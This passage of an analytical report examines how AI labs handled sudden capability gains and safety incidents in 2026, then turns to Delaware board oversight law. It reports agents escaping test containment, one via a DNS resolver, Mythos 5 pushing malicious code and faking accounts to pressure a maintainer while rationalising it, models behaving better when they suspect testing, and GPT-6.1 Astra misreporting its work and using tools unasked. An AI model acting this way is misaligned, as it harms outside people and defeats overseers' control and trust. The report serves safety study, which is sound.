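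More than half of the 700 agents took part, but nobody can infer from this how often an isolated agent would have started an attack. Once the agents could read one another's messages, one agent's idea could spread to hundreds that might never have thought of it.

All three causes contributed. Working isolation would have stopped the agents from coordinating, so an attack on this scale required weak containment. It also required considerable hacking skill. The motive fits what Højmark and colleagues found about training, although METR's investigation does not establish how the agents acquired it. On whether the skill should have surprised anyone, Epoch AI's account of the attack notes that Sol, which OpenAI released that month, had found several previously unknown flaws in real software during Irregular's tests. For anyone who had them, those results were a more specific reason to check the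 isolation than a jump on a general index.

### The UK institute's incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Agents working on a hacking exercise had gone beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organizations. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

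AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%), as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and one was among the 35 with Sol (3%). If the two models had been equally prone to such actions, Mythos 5 would have accounted for at least nine of the ten runs only about 2% of the time. The uncertainty is larger than that figure suggests, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

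Weak containment made the incident possible. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, as it normally did, and nobody was watching the runs live. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But Mythos 5 also went out of scope in some runs where it had everything it needed, and OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. Both Mythos 5 and Sol could consistently take over one of AISI's simulated company networks, so their different conduct is more likely to come from different propensities than from a difference in hacking skill.

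One admission in the report supports a review after large gains. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, but wrote that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." It had kept precautions chosen for a weaker model, which is the mistake described in the second premise of the case for jump rules. Steady progress could have led to the same mistake, since it also makes old precautions obsolete.

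Containment also failed in four other incidents that Anthropic found, in which Claude models reached the open internet because of a misconfiguration after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems in tests that summer. Martin reports that in most of these cases the models used basic means, such as exposed passwords. An attack that needs only an exposed password doesn't require a leap in reasoning, and developers could have prevented many of these incidents whatever the model's score.

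### Reasoning that excuses an attack

The institute then replayed the worst case in a simulation, where the model's actions could not affect anyone. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added more and more evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. With enough evidence, Mythos 5 said when asked that an attack would harm a real person, but when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run they observed. When its notes included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

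Mythos 5 often justified this by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified led to the conclusion that let the model continue, a pattern they call motivated reasoning.

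The finding that a model can excuse bad conduct in its reasoning is the strongest evidence that reasoning itself can contribute to such conduct, since a monitor reading that reasoning may also accept the excuse. This does not mean that better reasoners make more excuses. Mythos 5 made more than less capable Anthropic models did, but also more than some later models. The researchers suspect that the cause was training that favored finishing the task, though they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. Although written reasoning can mislead a monitor, the researchers also relied on it to find out what had happened.

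### Why newer Claude models attacked less

In a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Three Anthropic models that the company's index could barely distinguish give a striking comparison:

| Model | Capability index, September 2026 | Attempted attacks |
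|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 159.5 | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 160.7 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 0.3% |

If general ability determined conduct, these rates would be similar. A developer looking only at the index would have had no reason to worry more about Mythos 5 than about Opus 5.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the newer Claude models behaved better because of better training or because they realized they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. AISI therefore does not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. If the newer models behaved better because they recognized the test, their low rates of misconduct are weak evidence of what they would do when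 they believe nobody is checking, and better reasoning would be making conduct harder to measure.

Whether OpenAI's more capable models behave worse depends on the test. In AISI's scenarios, GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, Sol did in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra did in 32%, so conduct appears to worsen as ability rises. But in OpenAI's own test, described earlier, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra never did. Astra also stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. It may behave differently when it thinks its actions are real, but its attempted attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not it thought so.

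Ability and propensity also interact. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, they mostly cited a practical obstacle in their reasoning, while newer Claude models mostly reasoned that attacking was harmful or out of scope. Suppose a model attempts an attack in 20% of runs and obstacles stop nine attempts out of ten, so it completes an attack in 2% of runs. If its successor is just as willing but obstacles stop only half of its attempts, it will complete an attack in 10% of runs. Completed attacks become five times as common, although the model's propensity hasn't changed. A sudden gain in ability is therefore most worrying when only a lack of ability had kept the model from doing harm.

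### How well a jump predicts a specific danger

How well a jump in general ability warns of danger depends on how closely the two are correlated. Suppose that scores follow bell curves and a model gains three standard deviations more than forecast on a general index. If the index has a correlation of 0.8 with a specific dangerous skill, the best guess is that the skill will be 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 standard deviations above forecast, with a 95% range from about 1.2 to 3.6. If the correlation is 0.2, the best guess is 0.6 above forecast, with a range from 1.3 below to 2.5 above. The first result would justify restrictions before anyone had tested the skill, while the second would hardly change what a developer should expect.

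The ability to exploit software flaws probably rises closely with general reasoning, judging by Mythos Preview and by AISI's view that hacking ability follows from general gains. Ability in cryptography may too, if the jump is in mathematics. The abilities to evade detection and to help novices in a laboratory seem less closely tied to general reasoning. These judgments rest on a handful of models, and nobody has published enough forecasts alongside tests of specific dangers to calculate the correlations.

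It is uncertain whether better reasoning improves or worsens a model's conduct. Mythos Preview made a sudden gain in capability, yet it cheated less than the other models AISI tested. Mythos 5 was only modestly more capable than Mythos Preview, but behaved worse than any other model in AISI's attack scenarios. A rule requiring conduct reviews only after a sudden gain could easily have exempted Mythos 5, so developers need to test conduct in every new model. After a sudden gain, they can first test the skills most likely to have improved with it, while checking that the test environment could contain a model much better at hacking than the one they built it for.

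## How companies have weighed a jump against a release date

A developer that wants to test a surprising model properly usually has to push back a date. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done so several times since early 2025. Some of these delays began because staff were worried about what a model could do, and others because they had seen it misbehave or escape the environment meant to contain it. Only one, Anthropic's 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview, began because a model seemed to be getting much better in general.

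| Decision | Trigger | What the company held back | Length | What ended the delay, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Ability: possible help with biological weapons | Release | Almost a week of tests | Tests found less ability than staff had feared |
| Mythos Preview, February 2026 | Ability: early signs of a general jump | Wide internal use | 24 hours | The model passed a review |
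| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Ability: hacking | General release | No end date | Safeguards for a later generation of models |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Containment, then ability | Training runs and Astra's release | Two weeks for most runs, until 28 August for the largest | New security requirements and safeguards |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Containment | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Until 1 October | More safeguards and no internet access |
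| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Conduct | Release | Permanent | OpenAI turned to later models |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Ability ahead of safeguards | General releases, and full internal use of one model | Not public | Better safeguards |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Enough progress on safety and security |

These are only the delays that companies announced or reporters uncovered. If a model improved sharply and shipped on time, there would be no public record of it as a case, so nobody can tell from these cases how often a jump leads to a delay.

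### Worries about what a model could do

According to a 2025 Bloomberg Businessweek profile of Amodei, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told him in mid-February that year that they feared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then days from release, could help someone make a biological weapon if it lacked the right safeguards. The staff who test new models for dangerous abilities were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, so they worked from a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts, and Amodei joined by video. The staff offered to go without sleep and finish in 72 hours, which would have kept the release on schedule. Amodei replied, "If you do that, you will not do a good job," and told them to take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late.

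Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make such a weapon needed stricter safeguards. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached that level before those safeguards were ready, the company would have had to weaken the model, block some of its answers or not release it. The alarm turned out to be false, but staff could not have known that without running the tests. Exhausted staff might have reached the same conclusion in 72 hours, but there would have been less reason to trust it.

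A year later, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview for a 24-hour review, the company's first of its kind, though it did not suspect any particular danger. It wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems when staff used it. This is the closest public example of a jump rule in practice, and also the shortest delay in the table. A one-day delay is a small burden, but the company later acknowledged that the review missed the behavior that worried it most.

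Anthropic's second decision about Mythos Preview was to limit who could use it, because in testing the model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them on its own. The company offered it only to organizations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. It was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available.

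Anthropic said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. It had concluded that the catastrophic risks the policy covers remained low, and the policy had no threshold for hacking. A company that followed only its written thresholds could have sold the model to everyone. Supporters of jump rules can fairly cite this as a case where a list of known dangers was incomplete. But Anthropic restricted the model because of direct evidence about hacking, so a hacking threshold like OpenAI's might have led to the same result.

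In the autumn, Anthropic held back more models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as explaining that the company had paused general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei did not say in this passage which models these were or how long the holds had lasted. If the internal hold lasted much longer than a day, Anthropic had probably learned from its experience with Mythos Preview.

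### A model that behaved worse than its predecessor

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

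A jump rule might well have let GPT-6.1 Astra through, because a large gain that matches the forecast isn't a jump. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Capability thresholds might also have missed the problem, which was the model's conduct. GPT-6 Astra had already reached OpenAI's highest level for hacking, and OpenAI released it because its safeguards and conduct were good enough. OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra's conduct was not good enough only because it tested for this.

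OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to judge how bad the model was. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, approved of the decision to halt the rollout and compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. But he added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance program at Oxford, also welcomed the decision but said such choices "should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process". The case is hard to use as a precedent because, without knowing the size of the decline, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have released a model that was half as bad.

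OpenAI also paused internal access to a model because of its behavior. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that the model, which was trained for long tasks, failed in ways that none of the company's tests before deployment had captured. OpenAI used those failures to write new tests, improved the model's alignment, began monitoring whole sequences of its actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. No forecast of the model's ability would have revealed these failures, and staff found them only because some employees were already using the model.

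### Models that got out

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped all runs on its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code. The agents behind the attack had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The failed containment and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability led to the delay, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Astra had no part in the attack, but OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. When the model came out, Sam Altman said that meeting the safety standards for its level of capability had taken "some extra time", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. OpenAI also warned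 customers that the new safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defense.

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, another agent got past its network restrictions while working on an information-search task. It was not supposed to have internet access, but it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. The agent used this service to send questions to a public chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI said the incident had "exposed a gap" in its network restrictions and paused training again.

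This pause lasted between 6 and 11 days. OpenAI announced it on 25 September, five days after the incident, and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. OpenAI had said that before restarting it would confirm that it had closed the gap and have testers attack the system again. These conditions were much clearer than its promise in August to wait for more evidence of alignment.

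OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met the conditions. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. If these already existed on 1 October, which is unclear, the second pause ended too early, as the first apparently had. Condon reports that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again.

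Neither pause required a jump in ability. The agent in September seems to have exploited a mistake in the network settings that a weaker model might also have found.

### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's most expensive delay may be one that had no specific trigger. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. In a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that the decision was not prompted by a security or safety incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment.

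In Amodei's text, the six weeks apply only to pretraining, and the pause on general releases has no stated length. Some reports conflated the six weeks with the holds on finished models. Johnson, for example, applies them to the release of Anthropic's latest model.

There was no incident, but a few weeks earlier METR had found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, which may have been a signal. Amodei did not give that as the reason for moving the date, but it may well have made the company more careful about starting the next model.

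Delaying pretraining avoids the main weakness of a jump rule, because an untrained model can't attack anything or be stolen. But staff must then decide without test results from the model they are worried about.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). This could slow its progress more than the six-week delay, depending on how long those employees stay on safety work. Anthropic can extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it has not published criteria for that decision.

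### Who made the decisions

Amodei decided how long the tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet should take. Researchers at OpenAI raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jain explained the decision to the press, but it is unclear from the published accounts who made the final decision. Anthropic attributes its decisions about Mythos Preview only to the company as a whole, and OpenAI does the same for Astra.

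The board's role is not public in any of these cases. Anthropic's directors probably received its analysis of Mythos Preview, because the company treated the analysis as an update to its Risk Report and generally handles such updates like the reports themselves, which go to the directors. But that doesn't show whether they had any part in restricting the release, or whether anyone told them about the 24-hour hold in February. OpenAI's long account of Astra's delay does not mention its board.

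A board can reasonably leave a 24-hour hold to management, but withholding a finished model or moving the start of the next one by six weeks affects the company's revenue and its position against rivals. If the directors had no say in such decisions, they had little control over the trade-off between safety and profit, even though each one happened to favor caution. If they did have a say, the companies could have disclosed it with almost no downside.

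### Rivals, revenue and the stock market

When Amodei gave his staff more time in February 2025, Anthropic was about to close a funding round that valued it at more than $60 billion, and rivals were hurrying out their own models. He called the short delay "painful". Lost sales can explain only a little of this. Even at April's rate of $2 billion a year, double that of four months earlier, a week's revenue was about $38 million, and most of that would have come in without the new model. Amodei told Bloomberg Businessweek, "You can't really fight the market head-on," and losing ground to competitors in the middle of a funding round was probably the larger worry.

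By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was releasing models so often that skipping one may have hurt it less. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two smaller GPT-6 models later that month, so GPT-6.1 Astra would have been its third launch in about six weeks. The UK AI Security Institute had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 1 December. The timing was still awkward because news of the cancellation came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) noted.

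OpenAI was also under commercial pressure to cancel. It had just announced its second training pause and was dealing with reports of its agents probing government websites. Businesses were unlikely to want a model that misreported its own actions and used their tools without permission. Because cancelling may have served both safety and profit, the decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI will put safety first than it would have been in a quiet month.

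A delay in pretraining is different because it may push back every model that follows. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of the 6-to-12-month lead that Amodei thinks American companies have over China. He also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot compare how much it gave up each time.

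Anthropic had by then become a public company. Its share offering on 19 November raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after the offering, and its shares rose 15.9% that day. The price may have risen for unrelated reasons, so a single day's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that a delay will always lower a company's share price. Amodei called the decision to delay recent without giving a date, so the public cannot tell whether Anthropic made it before or after the offering.

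### Clauses about competitors

Both companies' safety rules take their rivals' conduct into account. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

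Anthropic had a similar clause in version 2.2 of its policy. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the world's risk. It would also have to acknowledge the danger publicly and urge the US government to act. The current policy, as described earlier, gives even more weight to what competitors do.

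The argument for these clauses is reasonable. If a dangerous ability is already available to anyone who wants it, withholding a second model with the same ability protects few people. But every developer can make this argument, and the added risks accumulate. Suppose a rival's unprotected model adds 10 units of risk, and four other companies then relax their safeguards and add 2 units each. Each can truthfully call its own share small, but together they have raised the total from 10 to 18.

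The clauses also work differently depending on where a jump leaves the company. A developer that jumps well ahead of everyone else has no rival with a similar model to cite as an excuse for weaker safeguards. A developer that only catches up with a rival may have that excuse, and may also be in a hurry to win back customers. It still needs a review, but can more easily justify skipping one.

Neither company appears to have invoked such a clause to shorten the delays in the table. But Anthropic's delays are not an offer to stop alone. Johnson reads Amodei's essay as a sign that Anthropic will not stand by while competitors pass it and hopes to push them toward a broader slowdown.

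### Staff who doubt that their models can be released

Six days before Amodei's announcement, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

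OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold back. Amodei then confirmed in an essay that Anthropic had already paused some releases and restricted one model inside the company. The essay makes the report more credible, but it doesn't show how many employees held these views or whether they knew the models best.

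Anthropic's reply also suggests a weakness in how companies weigh these decisions. Customers and investors can see when a release date moves, and the drawbacks of moving it are obvious, but internal use has no launch date. A company that postpones a release but lets its staff keep using the model may feel that it has acted cautiously while most of the work that could go wrong continues. The Hugging Face attack and the incident of 20 September both involved models that OpenAI was testing, not products it had sold.

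### Whether a delay is worth $300 million

Suppose a company must decide whether to postpone a release for a two-week review that would cost it $300 million. If its safeguards are inadequate, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that does $50 billion of harm. The expected harm from inadequate safeguards is then $5 billion, and a review that prevents half of such cases saves $2.5 billion on average. That figure has to be multiplied by the chance that the safeguards really are inadequate:

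value of review = chance of inadequate safeguards × $2.5 billion

The invented probabilities from earlier give these results:

| What the company has seen | Chance of inadequate safeguards | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|
| No results yet | 5% | $125 million |
| No jump | 2.4% | $60 million |
| A jump | 17.4% | $435 million |
| A serious incident | 61% | $1.5 billion |
| A jump and an incident | 86% | $2.2 billion |

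The review is worth its $300 million cost if the chance that safeguards are inadequate is at least 12%. The chance is that high after a jump, but not before the company has seen any results. After an incident, the review would be worth even five times its cost, which helps explain why OpenAI stopped training for days or weeks after agents escaped, while Anthropic stopped for a day after a jump.

The answer also depends on the length of the review. Suppose the first three days would prevent 30% of disasters and the full two weeks 50%. After a jump, the expected harm is 17.4% of $5 billion, or $870 million. The first three days prevent $261 million of it and cost $64 million. The remaining 11 days prevent another $174 million but cost $236 million. So the company should hold the model for three days, and longer only if the early tests find something worrying. This supports a short hold like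 Anthropic's, provided the early tests find most of what a longer review would.

Delaying a release costs a company more as its revenue grows. In the spring of 2025, $300 million was nearly eight weeks of Anthropic's entire revenue, so a two-week delay to one model could not have cost it that much in sales. As the cost of a delay rises, a company that weighs it against the possible harm from a release will want stronger evidence before it delays, unless it also believes that its newer models could do more harm.

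The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. Most of the $50 billion would fall on outsiders, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers stop working. If the company expects to pay for only a fifth of the damage, a review after a jump is worth $87 million to it, and a company that cared only about its own money would release the model on time. But some of the $300 million is not a loss to society, because customers who can't buy the delayed model may buy a rival's. If that rival is less careful, though, the delay also prevents less harm than estimated.

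The calculation also leaves out the risk during internal use. Suppose a third of the expected harm would come from the model's work inside the company. A review that postpones only the release wouldn't reduce that third, so its value after a jump would fall from $435 million to $290 million, just below its cost. Restricting internal use during the review would recover some of the difference, but it would also raise the cost, because the company's researchers would have to work without their best model.

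## What directors owe under company law and their charters

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed what its directors did about these delays, but company law sets a minimum both boards must meet. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are Delaware corporations. Delaware law lets directors decide largely for themselves how much risk a company takes, but under the duty of oversight they must make an honest effort to learn about the risks central to the business, and they must not ignore warnings.

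### Four cases on the duty of oversight

Caremark, a healthcare company, paid about $250 million in penalties and repayments after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. In *In re Caremark* (1996), the judge approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting such problems to them. They would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure to do so. He called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

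The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and set out two ways directors can breach their duty. They can utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or they can have one but consciously fail to monitor it, which includes ignoring its warnings. Either way, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The bank in that case had paid $50 million because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions, but its directors won because the bank had a compliance department that reported to the board.

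*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the first limb. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 a listeria outbreak from its plants killed three people. Managers had received several reports of contamination, but the board minutes did not show that anyone had told the directors. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The court let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for the company.

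*In re Boeing* (2021) applied the same reasoning to aircraft. Two 737 MAX planes had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and relied on managers to raise the subject when they saw fit. After the first crash, the directors waited more than three weeks to discuss it, on an optional call. The court allowed claims under both limbs to proceed, and insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

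Safety is probably as central to a company that makes only AI models as food safety was to Blue Bell. A board with no committee, schedule or rule for hearing about model safety would be in a weak legal position after a disaster.

### Why directors usually win

In an oversight suit, shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company, not to the people its product hurt. The shareholders must first persuade a judge, with detailed facts, that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. They can demand some company records to find those facts, but since 2025 Delaware has mostly limited these records to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Careful minutes can therefore protect a board. Minutes that never mentioned safety helped the plaintiffs in the suit against Blue Bell.

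Courts also defer to directors who have made an actual decision. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes they were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision was good for the company. Plaintiffs who cannot rebut this presumption lose, even if the decision was a disaster. Most charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith.

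Another obstacle, which matters more for AI, is that courts apply the duty much more readily when a company has broken the law than when it has taken a bad risk. In a 2009 case, Citigroup shareholders said the directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market. The court dismissed nearly all the suit because those signs were warnings about business conditions, not wrongdoing.

A case about SolarWinds, a software company, is closer to the release of an AI model. Hackers had hidden malicious code in its product, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded it. Shareholders sued, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack. In 2022 the court accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company and that the board's reporting was poor, but dismissed the case because the shareholders had not shown that the company broke the law or that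 its directors acted in bad faith.

A sudden gain in AI reasoning is not in itself illegal. Unless a statute requires the company to respond to such a gain, a suit against directors for ignoring one would resemble the SolarWinds suit more than the Blue Bell suit.

### A board that hears of a jump three weeks before launch

Suppose the directors learn three weeks before launch that a model has gained 14 points instead of the 5 that staff forecast, as in the earlier example, and that no test has found a danger.

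Under the first limb, a court would ask how the directors learned of the jump. If a standing rule requires staff to report large misses, the board has a reporting system and can show that it works. If a researcher happened to mention the score to a director, the board depends on luck, much as Boeing's directors depended on what managers chose to tell them. But the lack of a rule about jumps would not be an "utter failure" if a safety committee meets regularly and sees the company's test results.

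The second limb applies only if the jump counts as a warning. No court has decided such a case, so the answers below are estimates.

| What else the directors hear | Would a court treat it as a warning? |
|---|---|
| The safety tests gave clear results and found nothing | Probably not |
| The model did too well on the tests that were supposed to rule out danger | Possibly |
| Safety staff advise against launching until they have retested the safeguards | Probably |
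| The model recently escaped from a test environment | Almost certainly |
| A launch without further testing would break the law | Almost certainly |

A judge would mostly see the first row as good news about a product. A jump becomes a warning when it comes with a reason to think the company's precautions no longer work. That reason can be quite modest. If the board paper states that staff chose the safeguards for a much weaker model and have not tested them since, directors would find it hard to argue later that they saw only a good score.

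Directors must respond in good faith to a clear warning, but they do not have to delay the launch. They could ask for repeat tests within a week, hear from the safety staff without the chief executive in the room, and meet again before the launch. If they then launched on time and recorded their reasons, they would almost certainly not be liable, even if the model did great harm. Directors who read the same paper and moved to the next agenda item would take a real legal risk in the lower rows of the table, but little in the first row.

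If a board has adopted a policy that requires a heightened review after a gain of 14 points, such a gain is a warning by the company's own definition. Such a policy makes it harder for directors to ignore a sudden gain, but it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against adopting it, because a company that never defines a sudden gain has less to answer for in court.

In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, though only within their own area of responsibility. A head of safety who saw the score, understood that it made the safeguards doubtful and deliberately kept this from the board could be personally liable.

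### When directors may put safety ahead of profit

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, lists what its directors must balance: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

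In the earlier example, a review costing $300 million after a jump prevented $435 million of expected harm, but only $87 million of that would have fallen on the company. Directors of an ordinary company could probably still defend the review, for instance by pointing to the company's reputation, but they would have to connect it to the shareholders' long-term interest. Directors of a public benefit corporation can openly count the whole $435 million.

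Directors do not have to choose the option that looks best on the numbers. Delaware's public benefit corporation statute protects a decision that balances competing interests if the directors were informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and made a choice that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. A decision to launch on time would usually pass that test as easily as a decision to wait, so the statute does little to require caution.

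People hurt by a bad release cannot sue over how directors balance competing interests, because directors owe them no duty under the statute. Only shareholders can sue, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. Two percent of that is $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies, and many pension funds could meet it. But shareholders who sue have usually lost money, and they may object more to a safety delay than to a hasty release. An ordinary oversight suit requires no minimum stake.

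### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI's board has a stricter standard on safety than the law requires. A charity controlled the company, so when it restructured in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that they obtained, and considers the most important to be a term in the memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). Under that term, the company's directors must "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues and may not take the stockholders' financial interests into account.

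For the board in the example, this would remove the $300 million from the calculation, except where losing money would harm the mission. But someone must first decide that a jump is a safety issue. If management presents it as a question of product timing, the usual balancing applies. The mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is also broader than safety, so a director could sincerely argue that people would benefit from getting a better model sooner.

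The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes every director of the commercial company, in which it holds a 26% stake. The charity's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A jump rule needs this last power. The committee could then hold back a model simply because nobody understood why it had improved so much, without having to show that it had crossed a threshold.

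Normally, though, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene only if it knows about a problem.

Critics also doubt that the Foundation would oppose the company, since many of its directors sit on the commercial board as well. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", though she thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The charity's board did dismiss Altman in 2023, but employees and investors forced his return within days. This is evidence that the directors' legal power was real but not enough to make the dismissal last.

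The 2025 terms address part of the conflict of interest. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must not serve on the commercial board. The chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, meets that condition. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends commercial board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

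Attorneys general also oversee OpenAI. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the charity must give them 21 days' notice of any restriction of its governance rights, and they reserve the right to take disputes to court. It adds that senior members of the commercial company meet the attorneys general's staff every quarter, and the charity's directors do so twice a year. Unlike shareholders, the attorneys general can act without having lost money. But if a launch is three weeks away, the next quarterly meeting could easily come after it.

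### Anthropic's trust and its founders

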